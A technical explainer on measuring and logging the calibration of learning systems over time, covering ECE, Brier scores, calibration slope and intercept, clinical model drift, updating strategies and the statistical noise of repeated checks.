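# Logging a learning system's calibration over time and analysing the record afterwards

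## What calibration is and how it can change over time

Calibration is the agreement between a system's confidence in its predictions and how often those predictions turn out right. Confidence is expressed as a probability, such as a weather service's 70% chance of rain or an image classifier's 0.8 for the label "cat". *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which a calibrated system should get 80 right. In a perfectly calibrated system, this match holds at every level of confidence. A single prediction can't be well or badly calibrated, since a wrong answer at 0.8 may be one of the 20 expected errors. Two calibrated forecasters can even give the same day a 60% and a 30% chance of rain, because each forecaster's record averages over a different set of days (Gopalan and Hu, 2025, *Calibration through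 the Lens of Indistinguishability*).

A learning system is a program whose behaviour depends on parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts to fit data. A parameter update is any change to those numbers, from one small training step to a full retraining, and a checkpoint is a copy of them saved at one point in time. An update can alter the system's answers, its confidence, or both, so calibration is a property of a particular checkpoint on particular data. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) indexes both by time, with a model $f_t$ applied to data from a distribution $P_t$, and gives a separate calibration error for each of nine yearly cohorts from 2010 to 2018. A sequence of such measurements is a calibration trajectory, and a lasting change in it is calibration drift. The paper also distinguishes retraining, which changes the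 model, from recalibration, which changes only a correction applied to the model's outputs. Both change the confidence users see, so a history of updates needs to record both.

Tracking accuracy over time can't replace tracking calibration, because, as *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) notes, calibration can drift while accuracy holds steady. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) argues that the evidence for a clinical model should include how long and how badly its calibration was unstable, rather than just the usual single curve or number.

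### A worked example

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, using only two levels of confidence.

| Group | Predictions | Confidence | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 600 | 0.90 | 480 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| Low confidence | 400 | 0.60 | 240 | 0.60 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.78 (mean) | 720 | 0.72 | +0.06 |

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, here 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06. A positive value means overconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes the gap inside each group first, drops its sign, and averages the results in proportion to group size:

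$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right}_m - \text{mean confidence}_m\bigr| = 0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 0.06$$

The two figures are equal only because the system isn't overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. If 300 of the 400 low-confidence predictions were correct, or 75%, accuracy would rise to 0.78, the same as the mean confidence, and the signed gap would fall to zero. But the system would then be underconfident by 0.15 in that group and still overconfident by 0.10 in the other, so ECE would double to 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.12.

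Scientific papers usually report ECE, according to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), and current tests of language models are derived from it, as *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) observes. Its value depends on how the predictions are grouped. Real systems produce many different confidence values, so analysts sort them into bins, often ten of equal width. With ten bins, the altered example has an ECE of 0.12. With two bins, split at 0.5, both groups fall in the upper bin, their errors cancel, and the same predictions have an ECE of zero. The choice of ECE variant can therefore change which of two models looks better calibrated, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found.

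ECE can also jump when confidence barely changes, which Gopalan and Hu criticise. For example, a system might give confidence 0.5 to every answer and be right half the time, so its ECE is zero. If an update moves the right answers to 0.501 and the wrong ones to 0.499, and there is a bin edge at 0.5, ECE rises to about 0.5, although no user would notice the difference. Sampling noise is another problem. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can reliably estimate this kind of error from a finite sample without assumptions about the data.

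A reliability diagram shows the differences between bins that ECE hides by averaging. Each bin is a point, with its mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of its predictions that were right on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. The table above gives one point at (0.9, 0.8), which is below the diagonal and therefore overconfident, and another on the diagonal at (0.6, 0.6). In the altered version, the second point moves up to (0.6, 0.75). *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) includes a reliability diagram based on a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, which puts that bin's point slightly above the diagonal. The diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so it helps to plot a histogram of confidence beside it.

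### Scores for single predictions

The Brier score and log loss need no bins, because each is an average of scores for individual predictions. The Brier score is the mean of $(p-y)^2$, where *p* is the confidence and *y* is 1 if the prediction proved right and 0 if not. A right answer at 0.9 confidence scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. (Brier's original version sums over all possible answers, which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question, so a record should include the version used.) Log loss is the mean of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. Its penalty for confident errors is much heavier and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The 1,000 predictions in the table have a Brier score of 0.198 and a log loss of 0.596.

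Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. With ECE, a forecaster can get a perfect score without doing so. A system that gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.72 would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for deciding which answers to check. Its Brier score, 0.202, is worse than that of the miscalibrated original.

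A proper score combines calibration with refinement. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard decomposition into calibration loss, which comes from confidence that does not match the frequencies, and refinement loss, which comes from giving the same confidence to cases that turn out differently. In the example, calibration loss is 0.006 and refinement loss is 0.192, so calibration accounts for about 3% of the Brier score. In the altered version, calibration loss grows from 0.006 to 0.015 and ECE doubles, but the Brier score improves from 0.198 to 0.186, so anyone who logged only the Brier score would record the change as an improvement.

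### Level, spread and ranking

Medical statisticians usually describe miscalibration with two numbers from a logistic fit of the outcomes on the predictions:

$$\text{logit}\,P(Y=1) = a + b\cdot\text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *Y* = 1 means that the event happened, or that the answer was right. The logit, or log-odds, is zero at *p* = 0.5 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 1. Perfect calibration gives an intercept *a* of 0 and a slope *b* of 1. When the slope is 1, a negative *a* means that the predicted risks are too high throughout, and a positive *a* means that they are too low. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* (2024) describes a model that predicts a risk near 100% for patients of whom 75% have the event, and a risk near zero for patients of whom 25% do, while its predictions for patients in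 the middle may be fine. A slope above 1 means that the predictions are too close to the average.

Two published tests show the difference. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, applied an ovarian cancer model to 894 women. The slope was 0.93 and the intercept 0.81, so the error was almost purely one of level, and there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) reports an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 for a coronary artery disease model tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. That model's predicted risks were too high overall and also too extreme.

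Comparing intercepts from different logs can be misleading, because the intercept *a* can be fitted in two ways. The 2024 paper by Van Calster and colleagues holds the slope *b* at 1 while fitting *a*, so that *a* measures level alone. *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026) fits both together but still treats a negative *a* as general overprediction. On the 1,000 predictions in the table, holding the slope at 1 gives *a* = −0.37, which correctly indicates overconfidence. Fitting both gives *b* = 0.55 and *a* = +0.18. The sign flips because *a* in the joint fit describes the height of the curve at a predicted probability of one half, where this system made no predictions.

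An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee good calibration, because the calibration curve can still bend away from the diagonal. Many researchers use only one of these numbers. *Use and misuse of the calibration slope* (Stevens and Poppe, 2020) found that 17 of 33 validation papers relied on the slope as their only measure of calibration.

Calibration is separate from the ability to rank cases, which statisticians call discrimination. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen case without it. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so dividing every probability from the ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91 but make its advice dangerous. In 2019, Van Calster and colleagues discussed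 two British models of cardiovascular risk that had been tested on two million patients. The models ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, and at the usual 20% threshold it selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

### Three things that move a calibration curve

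A calibration curve can move because the model changed. Guo and colleagues tested an image-recognition network on the same images throughout training. Over one stretch, the error rate fell from 29% to 27% even though the network's probabilities got worse, as measured by log loss.

The calibration curve can also shift when the model stays the same, because the cases or their outcomes changed. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues, 2026) covers 25,344 admissions to Polish intensive care units between 2010 and 2020. A model fitted on the first four fifths of the admissions predicted that 44.4% of patients in the last fifth would die, and 40.5% did. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, and the calibration intercept was −0.204. Calibration slopes in this and three similar tests stayed between 0.99 and 1.19,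 so the predictions were mostly wrong in their overall level.

Calibration does not always worsen steadily over time. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested models that predict clicks on advertisements. Their calibration error was expected to grow with the time since training, but it did not. From one starting date, all three models predicted too few clicks on the first two days and too many on the fourth. Two measurements taken days apart could suggest a trend in either direction.

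Finally, the way of measuring can change while the model and the world stay the same. For example, a hospital may switch to another manufacturer's test. *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings* (Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues, 2019) gives this as one reason models do worse on new data. In the simulations of *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* (2022), such measurement differences moved the ratio of observed to expected events from 1.00 to values between 0.89 and 1.19.

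The choice of confidence scale also matters for language models. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a number and found that the three most common values made up at least 78% of each model's responses. Using a scale of 0 to 20 instead of 0 to 100 changed how well the stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, while accuracy stayed stable.

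A change of grader can also change measured calibration. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers an automatic judge that fails 10% of right answers and passes 30% of wrong ones. If such a judge graded the 1,000 answers in the table, with the same error rates in both groups, measured accuracy would be 78% instead of 80% in the high-confidence group and 66% instead of 60% in the low-confidence group. The signed gap would fall from 0.06 to 0.048, but ECE would rise from 0.06 to 0.096.

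A final score cannot separate these causes. Suppose an earlier test found the system in the table calibrated. Since then, an update may have raised its confidence on 600 questions from 0.8 to 0.9 without changing any answers. Or the model may have stayed the same while users began to send harder questions, so that answers at 0.9 are now right 80% of the time instead of 90%. Or the model and the questions may both have stayed the same, while a faulty new answer key marks 60 of the 540 correct answers at 0.9 as wrong. All three histories produce the same 1,000 pairs of confidence and mark. ECE, the Brier score, log loss, the intercept, the slope and the reliability diagram are computed only from those pairs, so they are identical in all three cases.

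Telling the histories apart requires a comparison in which only one thing varies. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) proposes fitting a small new model to recent data and comparing it with the deployed one. If the new model does much better, the world has changed; if both do badly, the fault may lie in the inputs, the labels or the surrounding software. This inference holds only if the deployed model has not been updated. If it has, a bad update would produce the same pattern as a changed world, so the analyst also needs to score the previous checkpoint on the same new cases.

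In the Polish registry, the apparent change in calibration may depend on how one outcome code was interpreted. In the last fifth of the data, 756 admissions carry a code whose meaning the researchers could not confirm, and they counted these patients as survivors. The model predicted about 197 more deaths in that period than were recorded. If roughly a quarter of the 756 patients had died, the gap would disappear. Other fields for the same patients record a good general condition and discharge with improvement, so a real fall in mortality is the more likely explanation, but the predicted and observed mortality rates alone cannot distinguish it from deaths miscounted as survivals.

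## Records of forecasts and outcomes, from weather services to hospital risk models

Weather forecasters issue probabilities every day and learn the outcomes soon afterwards, so meteorologists faced early on the question of how to grade a long record of confidence and results. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score for this purpose in 1950. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

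$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Forecasts with the same probability $p_k$ form group $k$, which holds $n_k$ of the $n$ forecasts. The event happened in a share $\bar y_k$ of that group and in a share $\bar y$ of all cases. Reliability is another name for calibration loss, so despite its name, lower is better. Resolution is high when the groups have very different event rates, meaning the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the overall event rate.

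The formula follows from the errors within each group. In group $k$, the average of $(p_k-y)^2$ equals $(p_k-\bar y_k)^2$ plus the variance of the group's outcomes, $\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)$. Averaged over all groups, that variance is the refinement loss. The total variance of the outcomes, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$, is the uncertainty, and the variance between groups is the resolution. Total variance is the sum of the variance within groups and the variance between them, so refinement loss equals uncertainty minus resolution.

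For the 1,000 predictions in the earlier worked example, resolution is 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.72)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.72)² = 0.0096, and uncertainty is 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016. The Brier score is then 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198.

Murphy's split also shows why the Brier score improved to 0.186 in the altered version of that example, although calibration got worse. Reliability rose by 0.009 and resolution fell by 0.009, which both worsened the score, but uncertainty fell by 0.030, which more than offset them. In a weather record, this would mean the weather had become easier to predict, and the forecaster would deserve no credit. The case is less clear for a system that predicts whether its own answers are right. Its "event rate" is its accuracy, which can rise because the system improved or because the questions got easier.

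The choice of score matters less for calibration than for refinement. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a forecaster whose calibration error shrinks to zero under the Brier score also achieves this under every other bounded proper score. Log loss is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't cover it. There is no such guarantee for refinement, and they construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of which does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on another proper score. The ranking of two versions of a model could also depend on the score, so a log should keep the individual forecasts for analysts to rescore later.

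### Judging a forecaster from the record alone

Murphy's groups ignore the order in which the forecasts came. The statistician A. P. Dawid made that order central in his 1982 paper *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Each day, his forecaster gives a probability of rain for tomorrow, knowing everything that has happened so far, including the results of earlier forecasts. A critic selects days by any rule that uses only information available the day before each one, then compares the mean forecast for those days with the share that were wet. Dawid proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must be certain that the two figures will converge for any such rule that keeps selecting days indefinitely.

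This is a much harder test than a reliability diagram because the analyst can choose which days to check. Suppose it rains on half of all days, but on 70% of the days after a wet day and 30% of the days after a dry one. A forecaster who uses the past frequency of rain will settle at 50%, and the reliability diagram will show a single point on the diagonal. But on days after rain, the forecast will average 50% while it rains 70% of the time. Dawid uses a similar case to show how little a reliability diagram can reveal. An analyst can run the stricter test only if the record keeps the days in order.

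If 80% of daily temperatures turned out higher than a forecaster's stated medians, an observer would conclude that the forecaster was biased. Dawid's theorem implies that the forecaster, to stay consistent, would have to dismiss the whole run as bad luck. Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of rational belief. It is also a reason for anyone keeping a log to give no weight to a system's own assurance that it is calibrated.

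In 1984 Dawid named his approach "prequential", from "predictive" and "sequential". It judges forecasters only on the forecasts they issued and the outcomes that followed, in order. How they made the forecasts doesn't matter, so the same assessment works for a doctor, a fixed formula or a model that retrains every night. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (Jenkins, Martin and colleagues, 2021) recommends prequential testing for hospital models that update continually. If a model changes with each new patient, each version can be tested only on the next patient, so hospitals have to validate the updating system as a whole.

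At a minimum, these conditions require recording every case's forecast, its outcome, and a time stamp showing that the forecast came before anyone knew the outcome. Without the time stamp, a forecaster could copy down the results and call them forecasts. Leaving out cases after seeing their outcomes does as much damage. In the worked example, deleting 67 of the 120 wrong answers at 0.9 confidence would leave 480 right out of 533, or 90%, and the system would appear perfectly calibrated. A complete record can be used to grade a learning system together with all its updates. Grading one version also requires noting which version made each forecast.

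### Can any method guarantee calibration?

*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) showed that no forecasting method of Dawid's kind is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. In the proof, the chance of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. For example, it rains with probability 30% after a forecast of 70%, and with probability 80% after a forecast of 30%. On the days with any given forecast, the frequency of rain therefore settles at a different value from the forecast.

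In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) describe forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the outcomes. The opponent can always keep a forecaster who follows a fixed rule from being calibrated. Foster and Vohra get round this by having the forecaster draw each forecast partly at random, so that the opponent cannot know the exact forecast when choosing the outcome. The forecaster can then bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies on any sequence.

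Both results hold because Oakes's forecaster doesn't randomise. Foster and Vohra's method needs no knowledge of the weather, so good calibration alone is weak evidence of skill. The system that gave all 1,000 answers a confidence of 0.72 was also calibrated, but its resolution was zero. Foster and Hart therefore argue in *Calibeating* that anyone looking for expertise should test forecasters by the Brier score.

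Something close to Oakes's example happens in hospitals, because they act on their forecasts and this can change the outcomes. The example can look contrived when applied to weather, since forecasts don't affect the weather.

### Fixed models in changing hospitals

A clinical risk model that nobody updates is useful for studying drift, because any change in its calibration must come from the patients, their care or the data. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) studied seven such models in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. The models predicted whether a patient would develop acute kidney injury in hospital, and included regression models, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network. The researchers fitted them to 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals nationwide, then tested all seven on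 each of the next nine years of admissions.

The models kept ranking patients about as well as before, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75, but all of them came to overpredict kidney injury. The overprediction grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the machine learning models. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period. By the end, a model that still predicted 7.7% on average would have predicted 24% more cases than occurred.

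EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe its record over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, predicted mortality rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, partly because the average patient had grown older, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. A log that kept only the ratio of predicted to actual mortality would show the gap widening, but not that both figures had changed.

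To explain the drift in the kidney models, Davis and colleagues compared it with changes in the data. The falling rate of kidney injury was strongly linked to the growing overprediction. Changes in how strongly test results and diagnoses were associated with kidney injury coincided with the models drifting apart. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, a Vanderbilt University thesis, adds a comparison with models of death within 30 days of admission. In those models, changes in the mix of patients harmed the calibration of the random forest, the neural network and one type of penalised regression less than that of the others. The evidence is only that the drift and the data changes happened at about the same time in one hospital system, so it supports these explanations but does not prove them.

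An analyst can't tell from the event rate alone which explanation is right. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients have a 5% risk and 20% have a 20% risk, and a model predicts these risks correctly. The event rate and the mean prediction are both 8%. If the high-risk group shrinks to 10% of patients, both fall to 6.5% and the model stays calibrated. If better care instead lowers the two risks to 4% and 16.5%, the event rate also falls to 6.5%, but the mean prediction stays at 8%. A change in patient mix harms calibration only when the model's predictions were already wrong for the patients who become more common. Flexible models may be wrong about fewer groups of patients, which would fit the thesis's result.

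Each diagnosis therefore needs its own fields in the log:

| Possible change | Fields to log | What to compare between periods |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | Dated outcome for every patient | Share with the event, beside the mean prediction |
| Patient mix | Inputs as the model received them, including gaps | Distribution of each input |
| Predictor–outcome association | Inputs and outcome, joined for each patient | Coefficients of a model refitted in each period |

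The logged inputs must be the values the model received. Hospitals often correct records later, and a model rerun on the corrected values may give a different prediction from the one the doctor saw.

### What updates do to the record

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested five ways of maintaining a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted the model to 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and tracked its performance on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. Most of the strategies followed a fixed schedule. The "closed testing" strategy used statistical tests to decide each time whether to leave the model unchanged, recalibrate it or refit it fully. The table gives results for quarterly updates, which used only the latest quarter's patients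 except in the last row.

| Strategy | Parameters re-estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Intercept | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | −0.754 | 0.791 |
| Recalibrate intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | −0.472 | 0.758 |
| Recalibrate intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | −0.451 | 0.771 |
| Closed testing | Varies | 0.116 | 0.575 | −1.658 | 0.118 |
| Refit everything | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | −1.835 | 0.021 |
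| Refit on latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 | −0.504 | 0.761 |

Changing one number each quarter worked as well as anything else. Refitting all 15 parameters on a single quarter left almost no relationship between predicted and actual risk (slope 0.021). A quarter had about 60 deaths, or four per parameter, so each refit mostly followed noise. With a slope this close to zero, the fitted curve is nearly flat, and its intercept is roughly the log-odds of the overall death rate (−1.88 for a rate of 13.2%). The intercept of −1.835 in that row is therefore not a sign of severe overprediction, though it is easy to misread as one.

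With eight quarters of data, refitting caught up. But longer windows also have a drawback. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an event becomes steadily more common over five years, a model fitted to all five is calibrated to the middle of the period and is already out of date when it enters service. A log of updates should therefore include the type of each update, the dates of the data used and the number of events in those data.

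No hospital could have followed the quarterly schedule in real time. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with patients who received transplants in one quarter and tested it on patients from the next, but one-year survival isn't known until a year after the transplant. The updated model would have needed outcomes that were still months in the future, which breaks Dawid's rule about available information. The ranking of the strategies may well stay the same with a realistic delay, but the benefit of frequent updates is probably smaller than it appears in the table. To catch this kind of error, analysts need a log that gives both the date of each outcome and the date it was recorded.

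*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that predicts whether patients in hospital with COVID-19 will survive for 28 days. The system checks its own calibration in a window of 2,000 patients, which moves forward 500 patients at a time, and updates its model whenever the average distance between the predictions and a smoothed calibration curve exceeds 0.03.

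Without updates, the model's calibration error was 0.047 in an early test on 1,889 patients and 0.119 in the 25,677 patients who came later. AUROC barely changed, from 0.772 to 0.758. Survival rose from 77.0% in the early group to 89.1% in the later one. That difference is about as large as the later calibration error, so the problem was mainly the overall level of the model's predictions. Correcting the intercept alone reduced the error to 0.021, and correcting the slope as well reduced it to 0.016.

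The figures have some weaknesses as a record of drift. The early test came from one hospital and the later one from twelve, so part of the change may come from differences between hospitals. One rule for excluding patients also depended on how long before death doctors had placed a do-not-resuscitate order. Nobody knows the date of death when the model makes its prediction, so Dawid's critic could not have used that rule.

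The overlapping windows limit how precisely anyone can date a change. Neighbouring windows share 1,500 of their 2,000 patients. If a new treatment suddenly opened a gap of 0.12 between predicted and actual survival, the first window to include 500 patients treated after the change would show a gap of about 0.03, and the full gap would appear only after four steps. An analyst needs the individual forecasts, not just the stored window scores, to redraw the windows around a suspected date.

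A record for the whole population can also hide changes in smaller groups. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on VA operations from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They tracked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, across 1.57 million operations, with and without updates. An automatic drift detector triggered the updates based only on calibration in the whole population. This led to two recalibrations of the mortality model, six of the readmission model and four of the pneumonia model.

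In the pneumonia model without updates, calibration worsened for men and held steady for women, so the gap between the sexes narrowed. Anyone who logged only the gap would have seen an improvement. Updating helped men more than women, and the calibration gap in the later years was larger with updating than without it. Men accounted for about 91% of the operations, so a correction fitted to all patients mostly reflects men. Without updates, the gap in accuracy between men and women grew, and accuracy fell further for Black patients than for White patients. Updating raised accuracy for both racial groups but did not close the new gap between them. The study was exploratory and made many comparisons without adjusting for their number, so any single trend could be due to chance. Checking for these patterns required a record of each patient's sex and race.

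### When the forecast changes the outcome

A hospital risk model is useful only if staff act on its predictions, and successful action makes those predictions look wrong. Van Calster and colleagues point out that treatment prevents some of the predicted events, and that nobody observes what would have happened without it.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a complication, and 30% of them would have it without treatment. Staff try to treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, but reach only 800 of the 1,000 in time. Treatment halves the risk, so the record will contain 60 complications among the 200 untreated patients and 120 among the treated ones, or 18% overall. The model will appear to overpredict by 12 percentage points. If the hospital recalibrates it from 30% to 18%, similar patients will fall below the treatment threshold and go untreated, and 30% of them will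 have the complication. The model will then appear to underpredict by 12 points. Raising the forecast back to 30% would bring back the apparent overprediction, because the outcome depends on the forecast, as in Oakes's proof.

Using a model can also change its inputs. Van Calster and colleagues note that staff may measure the predictors more carefully once a model depends on them, which can distort predictions based on the old measurements. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a study protocol, predicts that the diagnostic model T-MACS will lose performance partly because its use in hospitals changes both the mix of patients and the associations between predictors and outcomes.

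The log therefore has to include what people did. For each forecast, it should record whether and when anyone saw it, the threshold in force, and any treatment that followed and when it was given. In the example, an analyst with these fields could look at the 200 untreated patients, find 60 complications, and see that the original 30% was right. This works only if the untreated patients were typical. If staff left the healthiest-looking patients untreated, that group would have fewer complications and the model would again seem to overpredict, so the log should also include the reasons for treating or not treating, although busy staff may not write them down. Hiding the forecast from staff for a random sample of patients would give a cleaner comparison, where that is ethically acceptable.

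### Signs that appear before the outcomes

Outcomes also arrive late, and some causes of drift show up earlier in other data. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. Calibration drifted in all four, often before any detectable change in their ability to rank patients. Missing inputs and delayed data were early signs of trouble, while checks based on outcomes had to wait until the outcomes were recorded. These changes in data flow were also more closely associated with worsening performance than changes in the patient population were. This differs in emphasis from the kidney study, possibly because the kidney models ran on past records, while these systems had to use whatever data had arrived at the time.

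A record of forecasts can show that something has changed before any outcome is known. Davis and colleagues recount that alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% early in the coronavirus pandemic, and that its use stopped for a time. The rise alone could not show whether the extra alerts were wrong.

An analyst with dated forecasts and outcomes can establish that calibration changed, in which direction, for which patients and roughly when, but the cause is harder to identify. Kopanitsa excluded any system that was retrained or had its threshold changed during the study, so a change in the model could not explain the drift. In a system that keeps learning, an update and a change in the patients can happen in the same week and affect the calibration curve in the same way.

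## Telling a real change from noise

An analyst has to establish that calibration changed before looking for the cause. Every measurement uses a finite sample of outcomes, so it varies from week to week even when the model and the world stay the same. When the metric is ECE, this noise also adds to the measured error.

### Why ECE is too high in small samples

Take a perfectly calibrated model that is right 80% of the time in each of 15 equally filled bins. With $n$ predictions, each bin holds $n/15$ of them, and the share right in a bin varies around 0.8 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2\times 15/n}$. ECE drops the signs of these deviations before averaging them, so lucky and unlucky bins can't cancel. For a normal variable centred on zero, the average distance from zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times the standard deviation, which gives

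$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{0.8\times 0.2\times 15}{n}}$$

The measured ECE is 0.087 for 200 predictions and 0.009 for 20,000, although the true error is zero in both cases. If a service grew from 200 answers a week to 20,000, a log of weekly ECE would show calibration appearing to improve about tenfold even though the model had not changed.

The noise also hides real errors. Suppose the model's confidence rises by 0.05 in every bin while its accuracy stays at 0.8. With 200 predictions, the expected ECE rises only from 0.087 to 0.096, and chance alone moves ECE by about 0.017 from one sample to the next. The signed gap shows the change more clearly, going from 0 to 0.05 with a standard error of 0.028.

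Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulation, using confidence values modelled on those of real image classifiers. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so it does the most damage when a log is supposed to confirm that all is well. With fewer than 500 predictions, miscalibration had to exceed 10% before a test could detect it reliably, and detecting 2% took more than 10,000. (These percentages refer to a version of ECE that squares the gaps, so they don't translate directly into the ECE used here.)

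Using fewer bins reduces the noise, but overconfidence and underconfidence can then cancel out within a bin, as they did in the earlier two-bin example. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with sample size, so no single number suits both a week with few predictions and a week with many.

A stored expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to interpret without the sample size and the bin rule. The bin rule covers the number of bins, whether they have equal widths or equal counts, and whether the gaps between confidence and accuracy are squared. The log should also keep the individual predictions, so that an analyst can recompute old values under one rule. The analyst can then estimate how much ECE to expect from chance by repeatedly drawing random outcomes at the stated confidences and calculating the ECE each time.

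### Estimators that avoid fixed bins

The simplest improvement is to put the same number of predictions in each bin. Modern classifiers make most of their predictions with near-full confidence, so equal-width bins leave the lower-confidence bins almost empty. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, bins with equal numbers of predictions consistently gave less biased estimates of calibration error than equal-width bins.

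A debiased estimator subtracts an estimate of how much sampling noise adds to each bin's gap. Roelofs and colleagues also propose a "sweep", which divides the predictions into equally filled bins, starting with two, and adds bins for as long as accuracy never falls from one bin to the next higher-confidence bin. The sweep assumes that true accuracy never falls as confidence rises. The debiased estimator was better for perfectly calibrated models, and the sweep was better for realistic, miscalibrated ones. This is a problem for a log because the best estimator may change just when calibration fails. Smoothing the data with a kernel instead of using bins gave the least bias of all under perfect calibration but by far the most in the realistic cases.

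Cumulative measures don't need bins or a smoothing width. An analyst sorts the predictions by confidence, keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, and divides it by the number of predictions. The measure is the largest distance of this total from zero, or the range between its highest and lowest points. *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions* recommends these measures because an arbitrary choice of bins allows an analyst to fudge the results, on purpose or by accident. Chance still puts the measures above zero, even for a perfectly calibrated model. For the 80% model with 200 predictions, the largest distance would average roughly 0.035.

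### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when run once, and ten independent tests have a 40% chance of at least one. In monitoring, the chance is usually somewhat lower because each check reuses data from earlier checks. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, simulated ten checks of a growing record, each at the 5% level, and got at least one false alarm in 21% of runs. Testing at 0.5% each time reduced the rate to 3.0%, but this correction only works if the number of checks is fixed in advance.

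Ebrahim's test sorts patients into groups by predicted risk. In each group, it subtracts the expected number of events from the observed number and divides by the standard deviation. It then checks whether the results follow a smooth pattern across the groups, such as a tilt or a bend. If the group boundaries stay fixed, a hospital needs only four running sums per group to keep the test up to date. The sums cover the whole period since deployment, so a good first year can make a bad month harder to detect. Ebrahim suggests restarting them every month or quarter to follow drift.

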